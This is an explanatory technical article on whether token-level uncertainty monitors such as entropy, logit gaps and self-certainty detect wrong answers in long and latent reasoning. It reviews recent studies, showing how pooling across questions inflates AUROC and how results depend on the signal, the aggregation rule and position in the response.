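# Do token-level uncertainty monitors still detect errors in long and latent reasoning?

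## What does a token-level uncertainty monitor measure?

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token can be a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, and the decoding software picks one. A token-level uncertainty monitor uses only those probabilities to score the output for likely error. It takes little extra computation because the model already produces the probabilities, and it needs no second model or answer key. Engineers use the scores to flag answers for review, to decide how many times the model should attempt a question, or to stop an attempt early.

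Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Token-Level Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Model Reasoning* that much of the earlier work on uncertainty concerned short answers and classification. Models now often reason for thousands of tokens before they answer, and some do part of the work in vectors that never become text. Most of the evidence on whether the old scores still detect errors under those conditions is recent. It comes largely from mathematics and science problems given to open-weight models, whose probabilities anyone can read in full.

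### From logits to signals

At each position the last layer of the network produces one number per vocabulary entry, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, so only the differences between logits matter. Number the tokens from most to least likely, so that p₁ is the highest probability and z₁ its logit. The signals that recur in this literature are then:

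- Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, the spread of the whole distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. It is zero when one token has all the probability.
- Maximum probability, p₁, or its logarithm.
- Negative log-likelihood, −log p(y), where y is the token the model actually wrote. Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca (2026), in *LogitScope*, call it surprisal, and entropy is its average over all the tokens the model might have drawn.
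- The top-two gap, p₁ − p₂, also called the margin.
- The logit gap at rank r, z₁ − zᵣ, which equals log p₁ − log pᵣ.

These do not always agree. Suppose distribution A gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and distribution B gives one token 0.6 and forty others 0.01 each. Softmax never returns an exact zero, so let every other token in A have a probability of one in a billion.

| Signal | A | B | Less certain |
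|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 0.69 | 2.15 | B |
| Maximum probability | 0.5 | 0.6 | A |
| Top-two gap | 0 | 0.59 | A |
| Logit gap, first to second | 0 | 4.09 | A |
| Logit gap, first to twentieth | about 20 | 4.09 | B |

B is much less certain than A when measured by entropy, because its forty unlikely tokens add up, but A is less certain when measured by the top-two gap, because its two most likely tokens are tied. Both measures are valid, and which distribution goes with a wrong answer depends on what the tokens are.

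The signals in the last two rows of the table are both called "the logit gap", but they rank A and B in opposite orders. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between the first- and twentieth-ranked tokens in its main tests. A further test compares the first-ranked token with tokens ranked from third to hundredth, so the paper's findings about the logit gap do not automatically apply to the gap between the top two.

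*GCoT-Decoding* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a "top-2 logit gap", but its formula subtracts probabilities, so it is the top-two gap defined above. The difference between the top-two gap and a true logit gap matters most when the leading token's probability is close to 1. If that probability rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 and the runner-up has all the rest, the top-two gap rises only from 0.98 to 0.9998, while the logit gap doubles from 4.6 to 9.2.

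*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines "confidence" as the average of −log p over the k most likely tokens. The value rises when the runners-up become less likely. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this score does not use the negative log-likelihood of the written token. With k = 20, the score is about 18.7 for A and 4.4 for B, so it ranks A as more confident, which matches the ranking by entropy. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) uses a similar score, self-certainty, which averages over the entire vocabulary and measures how far the distribution is from uniform.

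### From token scores to one score per response

A response of several thousand tokens yields several thousand scores, which a monitor has to reduce to one. The reduction rule matters about as much as the choice of signal.

Monitors usually average the token uncertainties sₜ over all T tokens, S = (1/T) Σ sₜ. Zhang and colleagues divide by length because uncertainties are never negative, so a plain sum would make every long response look doubtful. When sₜ is a token's negative log-likelihood, exp(S) is perplexity, the standard metric for language models.

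The mean barely registers a spike in entropy at one token of a long response. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) describes entropy during generation as near zero at most steps, with sharp spikes at a few. Suppose a response has 5,000 tokens with an entropy of 0.05 each, and one of them jumps to 2.15. The mean moves from 0.0500 to 0.0504. Fu and colleagues similarly object that averaging can hide a breakdown at one intermediate step. Kang and colleagues defend the mean, arguing that an early error also lowers confidence in later steps, so the average does register it. Their only illustration, a pair of solutions to a quadratic equation, is thin support, but the mechanism is plausible.

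Taking the maximum token score instead of the mean avoids the dilution. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) treats both mean and maximum token entropy as established scores, and *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) rates each reasoning step by its least likely token. But with a maximum, one unusual word can determine the score of the whole response or step. The maximum also can't fall as a response gets longer.

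Worst-window rules are a compromise. Fu and colleagues average their token score over a sliding window of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, then score the attempt by its lowest window average or by the mean of the lowest tenth. A monitor can compute the lowest window average while the model is still writing, so it can stop a bad attempt early.

Other rules score only a particular part of the response. Fu and colleagues also score the last 2,048 tokens, reasoning that a solution that starts well can still go wrong at the end. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) defines windows over the first or last k tokens, or over a fixed fraction of the response, so that short and long responses are comparable.

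The narrowest rule scores only the answer tokens. Luo and colleagues append a phrase such as "So the answer is:" to the finished reasoning and average the top-two gap over the tokens that follow. They then multiply this average by a factor that grows with the length of the reasoning, so the final score does not depend on token probabilities alone.

### How to judge a monitor

The standard test is whether wrong responses get higher uncertainty scores than right ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong response scores as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half:

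AUROC = P(U_wrong > U_right) + ½ P(U_wrong = U_right)

If two wrong responses score 0.9 and 0.4 and two right ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong response scores higher in three of the four wrong–right pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When the pairs come from many different questions, a high AUROC may only mean that scores are higher on hard questions, not that they separate wrong from right responses to the same question.

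Calibration error asks something else: whether a stated confidence of 70% goes with being right 70% of the time. The common version, expected calibration error, sorts N responses into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of responses in bin b. Entropy and logit gaps are not probabilities of being right, so someone has to map them onto such probabilities before this measure applies to them.

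A monitor can be well calibrated but bad at ranking right responses above wrong ones, or the reverse. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) give an example of the first case in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* If a model is right 70% of the time and the monitor gives every response a score of 0.7, the calibration error is zero but the AUROC is 0.5, so the scores are useless for finding errors. A monitor that gives every right response 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50 has an AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated. Liang and colleagues surveyed 159 papers on uncertainty in language models. Of the 146 that test against correctness, 81 report only ranking measures.

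Neither number determines where an operator should set the alarm threshold. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) sets its thresholds on 100 questions that have a knowable answer and 100 that do not, and warns that these thresholds will not transfer directly to real traffic, where the mix is different.

### Why uncertainty might track error, and why it need not

The intuition behind these monitors, as Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) describe it in *HACK*, is that models often make things up when they lack the knowledge to answer, and that this lack should show as low certainty. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gives an example. If a model is writing about someone's field of study and spreads its probability over "painting", "acting" and "sculpture", there is a fair chance that whatever it writes is false.

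But the distribution is over the next token given the text so far, not over whether the answer is true. The same work on fact-checking separates uncertainty about which fact to state from uncertainty about which claim to make next and which wording to use. Only the first bears on error, but the raw probabilities combine all three. A model that splits evenly between "10 cents" and "$0.10" has high entropy even though both are the same answer. Some questions also have many right answers. In Zhang and colleagues' example, "Name a city in the UK?", uncertainty stays high however much the model has learned.

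Token type also has a large effect on the scores. Zhou and colleagues sorted billions of tokens from five reasoning models by the characters they contain. Mean entropy, computed over the top 20 candidates, was about 0.53 nats for ordinary word tokens and about 0.05 for tokens with digits. Later pieces of a word also scored as more certain than the first piece, presumably because the first piece mostly determines the rest. A response with more arithmetic will therefore tend to score as more certain than one that is mostly words, whether or not the arithmetic is right.

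A token's probability also depends on the text before it. Suppose a model wrongly writes that 17 × 6 = 112. On the next line it can copy the 112 with a probability close to 1, because 112 is the likely continuation of that text. Zhang and colleagues see this dependence as a strength, because later scores can then carry information about the quality of the earlier text. Both effects probably occur, and it is hard to say in advance which one dominates in a long solution.

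The most serious limit is that these measures can't distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct prediction. Entropy, maximum probability and the gaps depend only on the sorted list of probabilities, not on which token has which, so they are the same whether a distribution puts 0.99 on the wrong digit or the right one. No threshold can fix this at the token where the mistake happens, though nearby tokens might still help.

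Such mistakes are not rare. Simhi and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on short factual questions and collected wrong answers to questions the models could answer correctly when asked directly. Between 9% and 43% of those wrong answers had high certainty. Liang and colleagues found that errors became harder to detect as they limited the analysis to answers with higher confidence. This was true for every kind of signal they tried, including hidden states.

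Honest refusals can also have low entropy. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* reports that a trained refusal such as "I don't know" has the same low entropy as a confident, correct answer, and that the entropy signal inverts on requests for citations.

### The kinds of reasoning at issue

The base case is the long chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Models usually learn to write long chains through reinforcement learning or by imitating another model's reasoning. The responses Zhou and colleagues analysed average about 10,000 tokens. All the signals above are defined at every token, but the few informative tokens may be hard to detect among thousands of routine ones, and training for long reasoning may change what the probabilities mean.

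Compressed reasoning is still written text, but shorter. Developers produce it by training on shortened solutions, penalising length, or dropping tokens that seem to add little. A monitor can still compute every signal, but from a different sample of tokens. Compression might remove filler that only added noise, or the places where the model's alternatives were visible.

In soft-token reasoning, the model feeds back a probability-weighted mixture of token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, instead of choosing one token per step. Under distribution A above, the next input would be the midpoint between two such vectors. Entropy is as easy to compute as before, but there is no written token whose negative log-likelihood could be measured. High entropy may also reflect the model carrying several options forward, which the method is designed to do.

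Continuous-thought models feed their own hidden state back as the next input for several steps before they answer. These steps do not require a next-token distribution. A monitor can either measure uncertainty only in the answer tokens or apply the model's output layer to the hidden states, a technique called the logit lens. The logit lens produces a distribution over tokens, but training may never have required that distribution to be meaningful.

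Looped models apply the same block of layers repeatedly before they emit each token. They still output ordinary text and token probabilities, so the standard monitor runs unchanged, but an unknown share of the reasoning now happens between tokens. The logit lens can turn the state after each pass into a probability distribution over tokens, which gives a monitor a short series of readings per token instead of one.

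## Do the signals find wrong answers in long reasoning, or only hard questions?

A monitor can get a high AUROC on a mix of questions just by assigning higher uncertainty to the hard ones. That is enough for routing difficult questions to a larger model. But picking the best of several attempts, or catching the one attempt where the model made a mistake, requires scores that separate responses to the same question.

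### How pooling hides the difference

Zhou and colleagues give a small example. A model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first question right nine times, and the monitor gives all ten responses a certainty of 1. It gets the second right once, and the monitor gives all ten a certainty of 0. That makes ten right and ten wrong responses, or 100 right–wrong pairs:

| Pairs | Number | Right response scores higher | Tied | Wrong response scores higher | AUROC |
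|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Different questions | 82 | 81 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| All | 100 | 81 | 18 | 1 | 0.90 |

An AUROC of 0.90 looks excellent, but the monitor is useless for choosing among the ten responses to either question.

The general rule, which Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes out, is a weighted average:

AUROC_pooled = λ · AUROC_same + (1 − λ) · AUROC_different

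λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same question, which is 0.18 in the example. With equal numbers of attempts at n questions, λ can't exceed 1/n, so it is small for large benchmarks. Many studies collect only one response per question, which makes λ zero. Even a high pooled AUROC then gives no information about how well the signal separates right from wrong responses to the same question.

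Question difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Bulut took 192,000 responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and predicted which were right with an AUROC of 0.873, using a measure of question difficulty that ignored the text of the response. He also rebuilt a published classifier that predicts success from the first few tokens of a response. Its AUROC was 0.849 on pooled data but 0.496, about chance, within questions. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can even reverse the ranking of two monitors. A score that tracks which parts of a test are hard can beat one that does better within every part.

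*Think Just Enough* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) measured mean entropy over a first pass of up to 8,192 tokens. The benchmarks were AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which each have 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. For all three models on all three benchmarks, wrong answers had higher mean entropy than right ones, by 0.66 to 1.95 standard deviations. If both groups followed normal curves of equal width, that would mean an AUROC between about 0.68 and 0.92. But the right and wrong answers belong to different questions. GPT-OSS-120B missed only about four of the 30 AIME 2024 problems on its first pass, and its entropy may have been higher on those only because they were harder.

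Fu and colleagues found, across 4,096 attempts at each of 30 competition problems, that average confidence separates right attempts from wrong ones. If one pools all those attempts, though, at most one in 30 pairs of a right and a wrong attempt comes from the same problem.

### Five reasoning models and four signals

To measure separately how well the signals detect wrong answers and hard questions, Zhou and colleagues sampled 512 responses to every question in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond from each of five open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma 4-E4B and Gemma 4-26B-A4B. Of the 660,480 responses, 641,173 qualified for the tests of correctness, nearly all because they ended in an answer the graders could extract. The team then scored the same responses with four signals, averaging each signal over every token of the response.

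Their first measure, the within-question AUROC, uses only questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. For each question, it is the chance that a right response scores as more certain than a wrong one, and all questions count equally. Their second measure, a cross-question index, compares pairs of questions that the model answers with different success rates. It is the chance that the question with the higher success rate also has the higher mean certainty. Random certainty scores would give 0.5 on both measures.

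| Signal | Within-question AUROC | Cross-question index |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap, first to twentieth token | 0.615 | 0.740 |
| Self-certainty, top 20 tokens | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Negative entropy, top 20 tokens | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Maximum log probability | 0.528 | 0.659 |

These figures are averages over the fifteen combinations of model and benchmark. The cross-question figure was higher in all 60 comparisons, one for each combination of model, benchmark and signal, but the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only 34.

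The low figure for entropy is probably the most important one here, because most people try entropy first. Given a right and a wrong response to the same question, mean entropy over the whole response can be used to pick the right one about 53% of the time. For GPT-OSS-20B, which appears in both studies, Sharma and Chopra found differences in mean entropy of up to 1.89 standard deviations, while Zhou and colleagues' within-question AUROC for entropy was 0.510. The contrast is large, but the comparison is rough because the two teams ran the model at different levels of reasoning effort.

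The logit gap does better, perhaps because it keeps growing as the leading token's probability approaches 1, while entropy and maximum log probability hardly change. The exact rank of the token used for comparison seems to matter much less. In a separate set of responses, using the eleventh-ranked token instead of the third raised the within-question AUROC from 0.614 to 0.625, and going further down the ranking changed little.

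The two columns of the table are not strictly comparable. The cross-question index uses a question's mean certainty over hundreds of responses, which averages away a lot of noise, whereas the within-question AUROC uses single responses. So Zhou and colleagues also compared single responses in both cases. With the logit gap, the right response scored higher than the wrong one in 58.3% of same-question pairs and 80.1% of different-question pairs. (The 58.3% is lower than the 0.615 in the table because here questions with more right–wrong pairs count for more.) Different-question pairs made up 99.05% of the total, so the pooled AUROC was 0.799, which on its own would make the logit gap look like a good error detector.

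The difference is smaller when both measures cover the same questions. The cross-question index includes questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, which are easy to tell apart, while the within-question AUROC has to leave them out. Zhou and colleagues limited both measures to questions with mixed results, which left 865 of the 1,290 combinations of model and question. The cross-question index for the logit gap fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and its lead over the within-question AUROC shrank to 0.051, with a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.112. For entropy the lead was 0.076, and the interval stayed above zero. So a good part of the advantage comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, which also come up in deployment. Among questions with mixed results, the logit gap is mediocre at ranking both questions and responses, and may not be much better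 at the first than the second.

Using a signal with an AUROC of 0.6 can make some decisions worse. When Zhou and colleagues drew 256 responses per question and chose the one with the highest self-certainty, accuracy was 73.85%, compared with 78.71% for a plain majority vote over the same responses. Weighting the votes by self-certainty raised accuracy to 79.63%. But a gain like that doesn't show that a signal ranks responses well, because a weighted vote doesn't depend only on ranking. If four of five responses give the same wrong answer with certainty 1 and the fifth gives the right answer with certainty 2, the ranking is perfect but the wrong answer still wins by 4 to 2.

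The mix of words and digits in each response adds some noise to the logit gap, but correcting for it does not make the logit gap a good detector of wrong responses. Zhou and colleagues tried several corrections, and each helped a little. Leaving out tokens with digits, along with a few unclassifiable ones, raised the within-question AUROC by 0.008. Counting only the first piece of each word or number raised it by 0.003. Giving words, punctuation, symbols and digits equal weight raised the average over the five models from about 0.615 to 0.626.

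The responses seem to contain more information than these averages extract. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tests confidence that the model states in words, over nine benchmarks and four models. Stated confidence still had an AUROC of 0.74 when attempts were compared only across questions with the same difficulty score. This figure is not directly comparable to 0.615, because the tasks are different and include agent work, and matching on difficulty is a looser control than comparing attempts at one question. Still, it is evidence that right and wrong attempts can differ in ways that are detectable from a model's own output.

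### Early tokens and late tokens

Averaging over a whole response may also blur information that sits in one part of it. Zhou and colleagues kept the responses and the signal fixed and changed only which tokens they scored. With the logit gap, the results were:

| Tokens scored | Within-question AUROC | Cross-question index |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.723 |
| Last 1,000 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
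| Whole response | 0.615 | 0.740 |

The first 1,000 tokens are almost as good as the whole response for ranking questions, but they carry no detectable information about which response to a given question will be right. The first 500 tokens give a cross-question index of 0.691. It makes sense that the model's certainty reflects the question at this stage, because many of the decisive steps are still to come.

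Bulut reached a similar result with a different design. He fixed his analysis plan in advance, then predicted whether a response would succeed using only information available before the model began answering: the question's official difficulty level, its topic, a few counts of characters and symbols, and which of two small models was used. These predictions had an AUROC of 0.83 on held-out problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Adding fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens of the response, including entropy, surprisal and features of the hidden states, raised the AUROC to 0.85, a gain of 0.026 (95% interval −0.054 to 0.167). With only 17 test problems, the study can't rule out a moderate gain. But a monitor has to beat the 0.83 baseline to show that it detects something in the reasoning itself.

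Late tokens are somewhat better than the whole response for telling right from wrong responses to the same question. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the tokens of the final answer had a within-question AUROC of 0.633. The last 5% of the response reached 0.651, the highest of the windows defined as a fraction of length. Using only the last 1,000 tokens instead of the whole response helped entropy more than the logit gap, raising entropy's AUROC from 0.532 to 0.589. These figures are averages, and results varied widely by model and benchmark. For the last 1,000 tokens, the logit gap's AUROC ranged from 0.509 to 0.737.

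The late signal extends beyond the final answer. When Zhou and colleagues deleted the final-answer tokens from the last 1,000 tokens, the AUROC changed only from 0.626 to 0.628. They also split the summary that a model writes after its reasoning into four equal parts. The AUROC was 0.537 in the first quarter and 0.621 in the last. A summary's content changes with position, so this test can't separate the effect of position from that of content.

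### A stricter test of entropy

*Token-Level Verification under Controlled Evaluation* (Chi, 2026), a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is more critical of entropy. Chi notes that published AUROCs for token-level verifiers of mathematical reasoning range from about 0.55 to above 0.80. Chi sampled 64 solutions per problem, kept problems with at least two right and two wrong solutions, and compared each solution only with others for the same problem. On hard problems, entropy-based methods scored between 0.60 and 0.75, although they appear to exceed 0.80 in less controlled tests.

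Chi's study does not directly show that pooling inflated an entropy score from 0.60 to 0.80. The 0.80 comes from the range that other studies report, not from a before-and-after measurement on the same data. In Chi's own pooled test, the entropy of the final token had an AUROC of only 0.54 for one model and 0.57 for the other, which is lower than the score without pooling.

The range of 0.60 to 0.75 overstates how well the signals detect errors, because Chi used each problem's labels to choose whether high or low entropy counted as a sign of error, whichever worked better. Suppose a signal has an AUROC of 0.3 on one problem and 0.7 on another. A monitor that always counts high entropy as a sign of error averages 0.5. Flipping the signal on the first problem raises the average to 0.7, but nobody can do this in practice without already knowing the answers. When Chi shuffled the labels at random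 to measure the effect of flipping, the AUROC was still 0.58 to 0.60. According to the abstract of *Token-Level Verification under Controlled Evaluation*, the methods beat that level by 0.00 to 0.17.

When Chi instead learned one direction from other problems and applied it to new ones, as a real monitor must, the scores for final-token entropy dropped from 0.72 and 0.75 to 0.47 and 0.48. Mean entropy over the whole solution did about as badly, at 0.53 and 0.48. Chi shows how this happens with a problem about how many times to expect a prime number in 720 rolls of a die. A correct solution (360) ended with an entropy of 0.012, while two wrong ones ended at 0.008 (1,080) and 0.341 (480). High entropy exposes the error in the 480 answer, but the 1,080 answer had slightly lower entropy than the correct one.

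The hard-problem results come from only 62 and 64 problems and from two models that were not trained for reasoning, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Chi lists reasoning models as an open question. Zhou and colleagues' data are the better guide to those models, and their 0.532 for mean entropy is close to Chi's fixed-direction figures, even though the models and response lengths are very different. Chi's methods mostly use entropy, and Chi did not test the logit gap.

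### Why a single chain can look certain

A simple piece of probability explains much of this. Let x be the question, a an answer and r a chain of thought. The model's overall probability of giving the answer a is a sum over all the chains that it might write:

P(a|x) = Σᵣ P(r|x) · P(a|x, r)

A monitor that scores the answer tokens of one response has P(a|x, r) for one chain r. It does not have the sum.

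Suppose 60% of a model's chains lead to the answer 12 and 40% lead to 15. At the end of each chain, the model gives that chain's answer a probability of 0.99 and a third answer the remaining 0.01. Then P(12|x) = 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594 and P(15|x) = 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.396. The model is split about 60/40 between the two answers, yet every response that answers 12 or 15 gives that answer a probability of 0.99. If 12 is right, the monitor reports 0.99 on responses that are right only about 60% of the time, and its within-question AUROC between the 12s and the 15s is exactly 0.5 because they all have the same score.

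In terms of entropy, the uncertainty about the answer splits into two parts:

H(A|x) = H(A|x, R) + I(A; R|x)

The first term is the average uncertainty about the answer that remains once the chain is finished. The second, called mutual information, is the uncertainty about which answer the chain will lead to. In the example, the total is 0.72 nats, with 0.06 from the first term and 0.67 from the second (they don't add up exactly because of rounding). The answer tokens of one response reflect only the first term.

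Sampling several responses reveals the second part. Ten responses would typically include about six answers of 12 and four of 15, and the chance that all ten agree is below 1%. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) builds on the same sum and points out that an answer can be very likely because many chains support it, even if no single chain is likely. But if the right answer is 15, a majority vote will usually return 12, and the disagreement is only a sign that the question is difficult for this model.

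Chains that end in 12 and chains that end in 15 must differ somewhere before the answer. Suppose they share their text up to one word, where the model chooses between two methods with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The entropy at that word is 0.67 nats whichever method the model picks, because entropy depends only on the probabilities of the options. A high value there marks the question as uncertain and gives both responses the same score. The negative log-likelihood of the chosen word does differ, at 0.51 nats for the more likely method and 0.92 for the other. Averaged over 10,000 tokens, that difference changes the mean by 0.00004 nats.

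This fits the pattern in Zhou and colleagues' data, where certainty ranks questions better than it ranks responses to the same question, but it is an extreme case. If every real chain ended at 0.99 regardless of its answer, the final-answer tokens could not have reached a within-question AUROC of 0.633, so some wrong chains evidently end with lower certainty than right ones.

### Evidence from vision-language models

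If the explanation is right, reasoning should make answer-token probabilities a worse guide to error, while agreement between samples should remain reliable. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) comes close to testing this with models that answer questions about images. It compares the same models with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and compares one of them with a related model trained to reason. Its scores cover only the tokens of the final answer.

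Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio. It describes how fast the error rate falls as an operator discards the answers with the highest uncertainty first. A perfect ranking gives 1, a random one gives 0, and a negative value is worse than random. For the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, the results were:

| | No written reasoning | Prompted to reason | Reasoning-trained |
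|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Rejection ratio, mean answer entropy | 0.413 | 0.171 | −0.056 |
| Rejection ratio, agreement among ten samples | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

As the model became more accurate, the entropy of its answer went from predicting errors moderately well to not predicting them. Agreement between samples became a better predictor of errors.

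Welch and colleagues then looked for what was inflating the model's confidence. It was not the length of the chains, since longer chains went with lower confidence. On MathVista, the probability of the eventual answer rose over the course of the chain at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. On OK-VQA, where questions about a picture require outside knowledge, they masked every mention of the predicted answer in the reasoning and had the model score the same answer again. The rejection ratio for the answer's probability rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 measured without any reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is good evidence that the chain itself makes the answer look certain.

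The editing worked less well on mathematics. On MathVista, masking the answer raised the ratio only from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 without reasoning. One likely reason is that the earlier steps of a calculation still imply the result after the number is masked. Random masking made results on MathVista worse, so the edits probably also damaged reasoning that the model needed.

The overall pattern has exceptions. On a task of naming cat and dog breeds, where reasoning did not improve accuracy, agreement between samples also became a worse guide, its score falling from 0.525 to 0.264 with prompted reasoning. On MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level questions about images, the score for the reasoning-trained model's answer entropy fell only a little, from 0.479 to 0.403.

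Two differences limit how far these results apply to long written reasoning. The chains were short, averaging about 170 tokens on MathVista with prompting and 1,400 for the reasoning-trained model. The rejection ratio also ranks answers to different questions, so it does not measure whether a score separates two responses to the same question. Welch and colleagues show that answer tokens can lose even their information about which questions are hard. Zhou and colleagues found a weaker form of this loss in text. In all five of their models, scoring only the answer ranked questions less well than scoring the reasoning or the summary. For four of the five, however, the answer was the best of these three parts for comparing responses to the same question.

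## Does the signal weaken as the chain gets longer?

Suppose a model is unsure at 20 tokens of its reasoning, each with 2 nats more entropy than usual. Those tokens raise the mean entropy by 0.08 nats in a 500-token solution, but by only 0.002 nats in a 20,000-token chain.

Whether a monitor can detect the rise depends on how much the mean varies anyway. If token entropies are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, chance alone shifts the mean by about 0.022 nats in the short solution and 0.0035 in the long chain. The rise is then 3.6 times as large as the noise in the first case and 0.6 times as large in the second. In general, for k uncertain tokens with δ extra nats each, among T tokens whose entropies have a standard deviation of σ:

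signal / noise = (kδ / T) / (σ / √T) = kδ / (σ√T)

The ratio shrinks as the chain grows only if k stays the same. If a chain 40 times as long also has 40 times as many uncertain tokens, the ratio goes up, and averaging over the long chain helps. Dilution is a problem when only a few tokens bear on the error.

### A few tokens carry most of the entropy

Most tokens in long written reasoning seem to be routine. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured entropy at 45.9 million tokens from three models of 7 to 32 billion parameters that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to total entropy. Among the 20% with the highest entropy, the most common words were transitions such as "wait" and "but". The paper's list of common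 words includes only complete English words, so it can't show how much entropy symbols and word fragments carry.

Guan and colleagues conclude that mean entropy works as a rough count of transition words. If so, a monitor that averages entropy over a long chain mostly measures how often the model changes direction. Such changes are ambiguous evidence of error, because a model may write "wait" when it has gone wrong or when it has just caught a mistake. In their example, a model solves a geometry problem correctly, makes a slip while checking the answer, and then writes "Wait" repeatedly without resolving the contradiction.

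Their remedy is to divide the mean entropy in a sliding window of recent text by the mean over everything written so far. A window at 0.6 nats in a chain that averages 0.3 scores 2. When the score passes a set threshold, the software ends the reasoning and prompts the model for its answer. Because the window has a fixed size, a burst of uncertainty near token 15,000 counts about as much as one near token 1,500. But the method is meant to cut off reasoning that has stopped being useful, which is a different task from separating wrong responses from right ones.

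Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, measure uncertainty at only a few positions in the chain. Their premise is that models plan only a step or so ahead. In one test, a model counted digits to decide whether a total was odd or even, and a readout trained on its hidden states predicted the answer no better than chance until the last digit. If models plan this way, most tokens would be easy local continuations, and a few pivotal positions would determine how reliable the whole chain is. Scoring only the top k positions improved three common uncertainty measures by up to 6 percentage points over scoring the whole chain, which fits the idea that easy tokens dilute the signal.

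A monitor that scores only the most uncertain tokens will tend to flag long responses unless it is corrected for length. If one token in a thousand has an entropy above 2 nats, a 500-token solution contains 0.5 such tokens on average and a 20,000-token chain contains 20. The ten most uncertain tokens in the long chain will therefore have higher entropy, even if its reasoning is just as good.

### Three kinds of length

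People use "length" to mean three things. The first is the number of tokens in the finished response. The second is the number of steps, which depends on both the response and the rule that splits it into steps. The third is position, or how far into a response a token comes, measured in tokens or as a share of the whole.

Total token count and position within a response can give opposite answers. Error signals might be weaker in 20,000-token responses than in 2,000-token ones, and still be stronger near the end of each response than near its start, as they were in Zhou and colleagues' data. Researchers can test position by comparing prefixes of the same responses, but to test token count they have to compare responses of different lengths, which often come from questions of different difficulty.

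### When more tokens stop helping

In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) tested whether the uncertainty signal depends on position in the response. They took one response per question, measured uncertainty over its first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and compared each prefix with the whole response. The models ranged from Qwen3.5-2B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench (programming). The team excluded model-dataset combinations with unsuitable failure rates and split one by difficulty, which left 23.

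For each prefix, a logistic regression combined the mean and the maximum of five signals, including entropy and the top-two gap. The team scored it by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong responses that the monitor flags. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the failure rate, not 0.5.

In 14 of the 23 pairs, some prefix gave a higher PR-AUC than the whole response. Thoria and colleagues call the best such prefix the commitment point. On their account, the model has settled on a wrong approach by then, and later tokens only add noise. For Gemma 4 31B on LiveCodeBench, PR-AUC was 0.430 with the first 256 tokens and 0.374 with the whole response. Thoria and colleagues say the other nine pairs show persistent uncertainty, in which each additional stretch of text should help. For Llama-3.1-8B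 on MATH-500, PR-AUC rose from 0.76 with 128 tokens to 0.82 with the whole response.

The team reports that the framework's predictions held in 20 of 23 pairs, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. A pair counts as committed only if some prefix beats the whole response, so the positive gain in all 14 committed pairs follows largely from the definition. Six of the nine persistent pairs matched the prediction, and the other three were within 0.003 of zero. Picking the best of several prefixes also favours a positive result. If each of six prefixes had an independent, even chance of beating the whole response, at least one would do so 98% of the time, though real prefixes overlap, so the true figure is lower. The average gain in the committed pairs was only 0.013, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.020.

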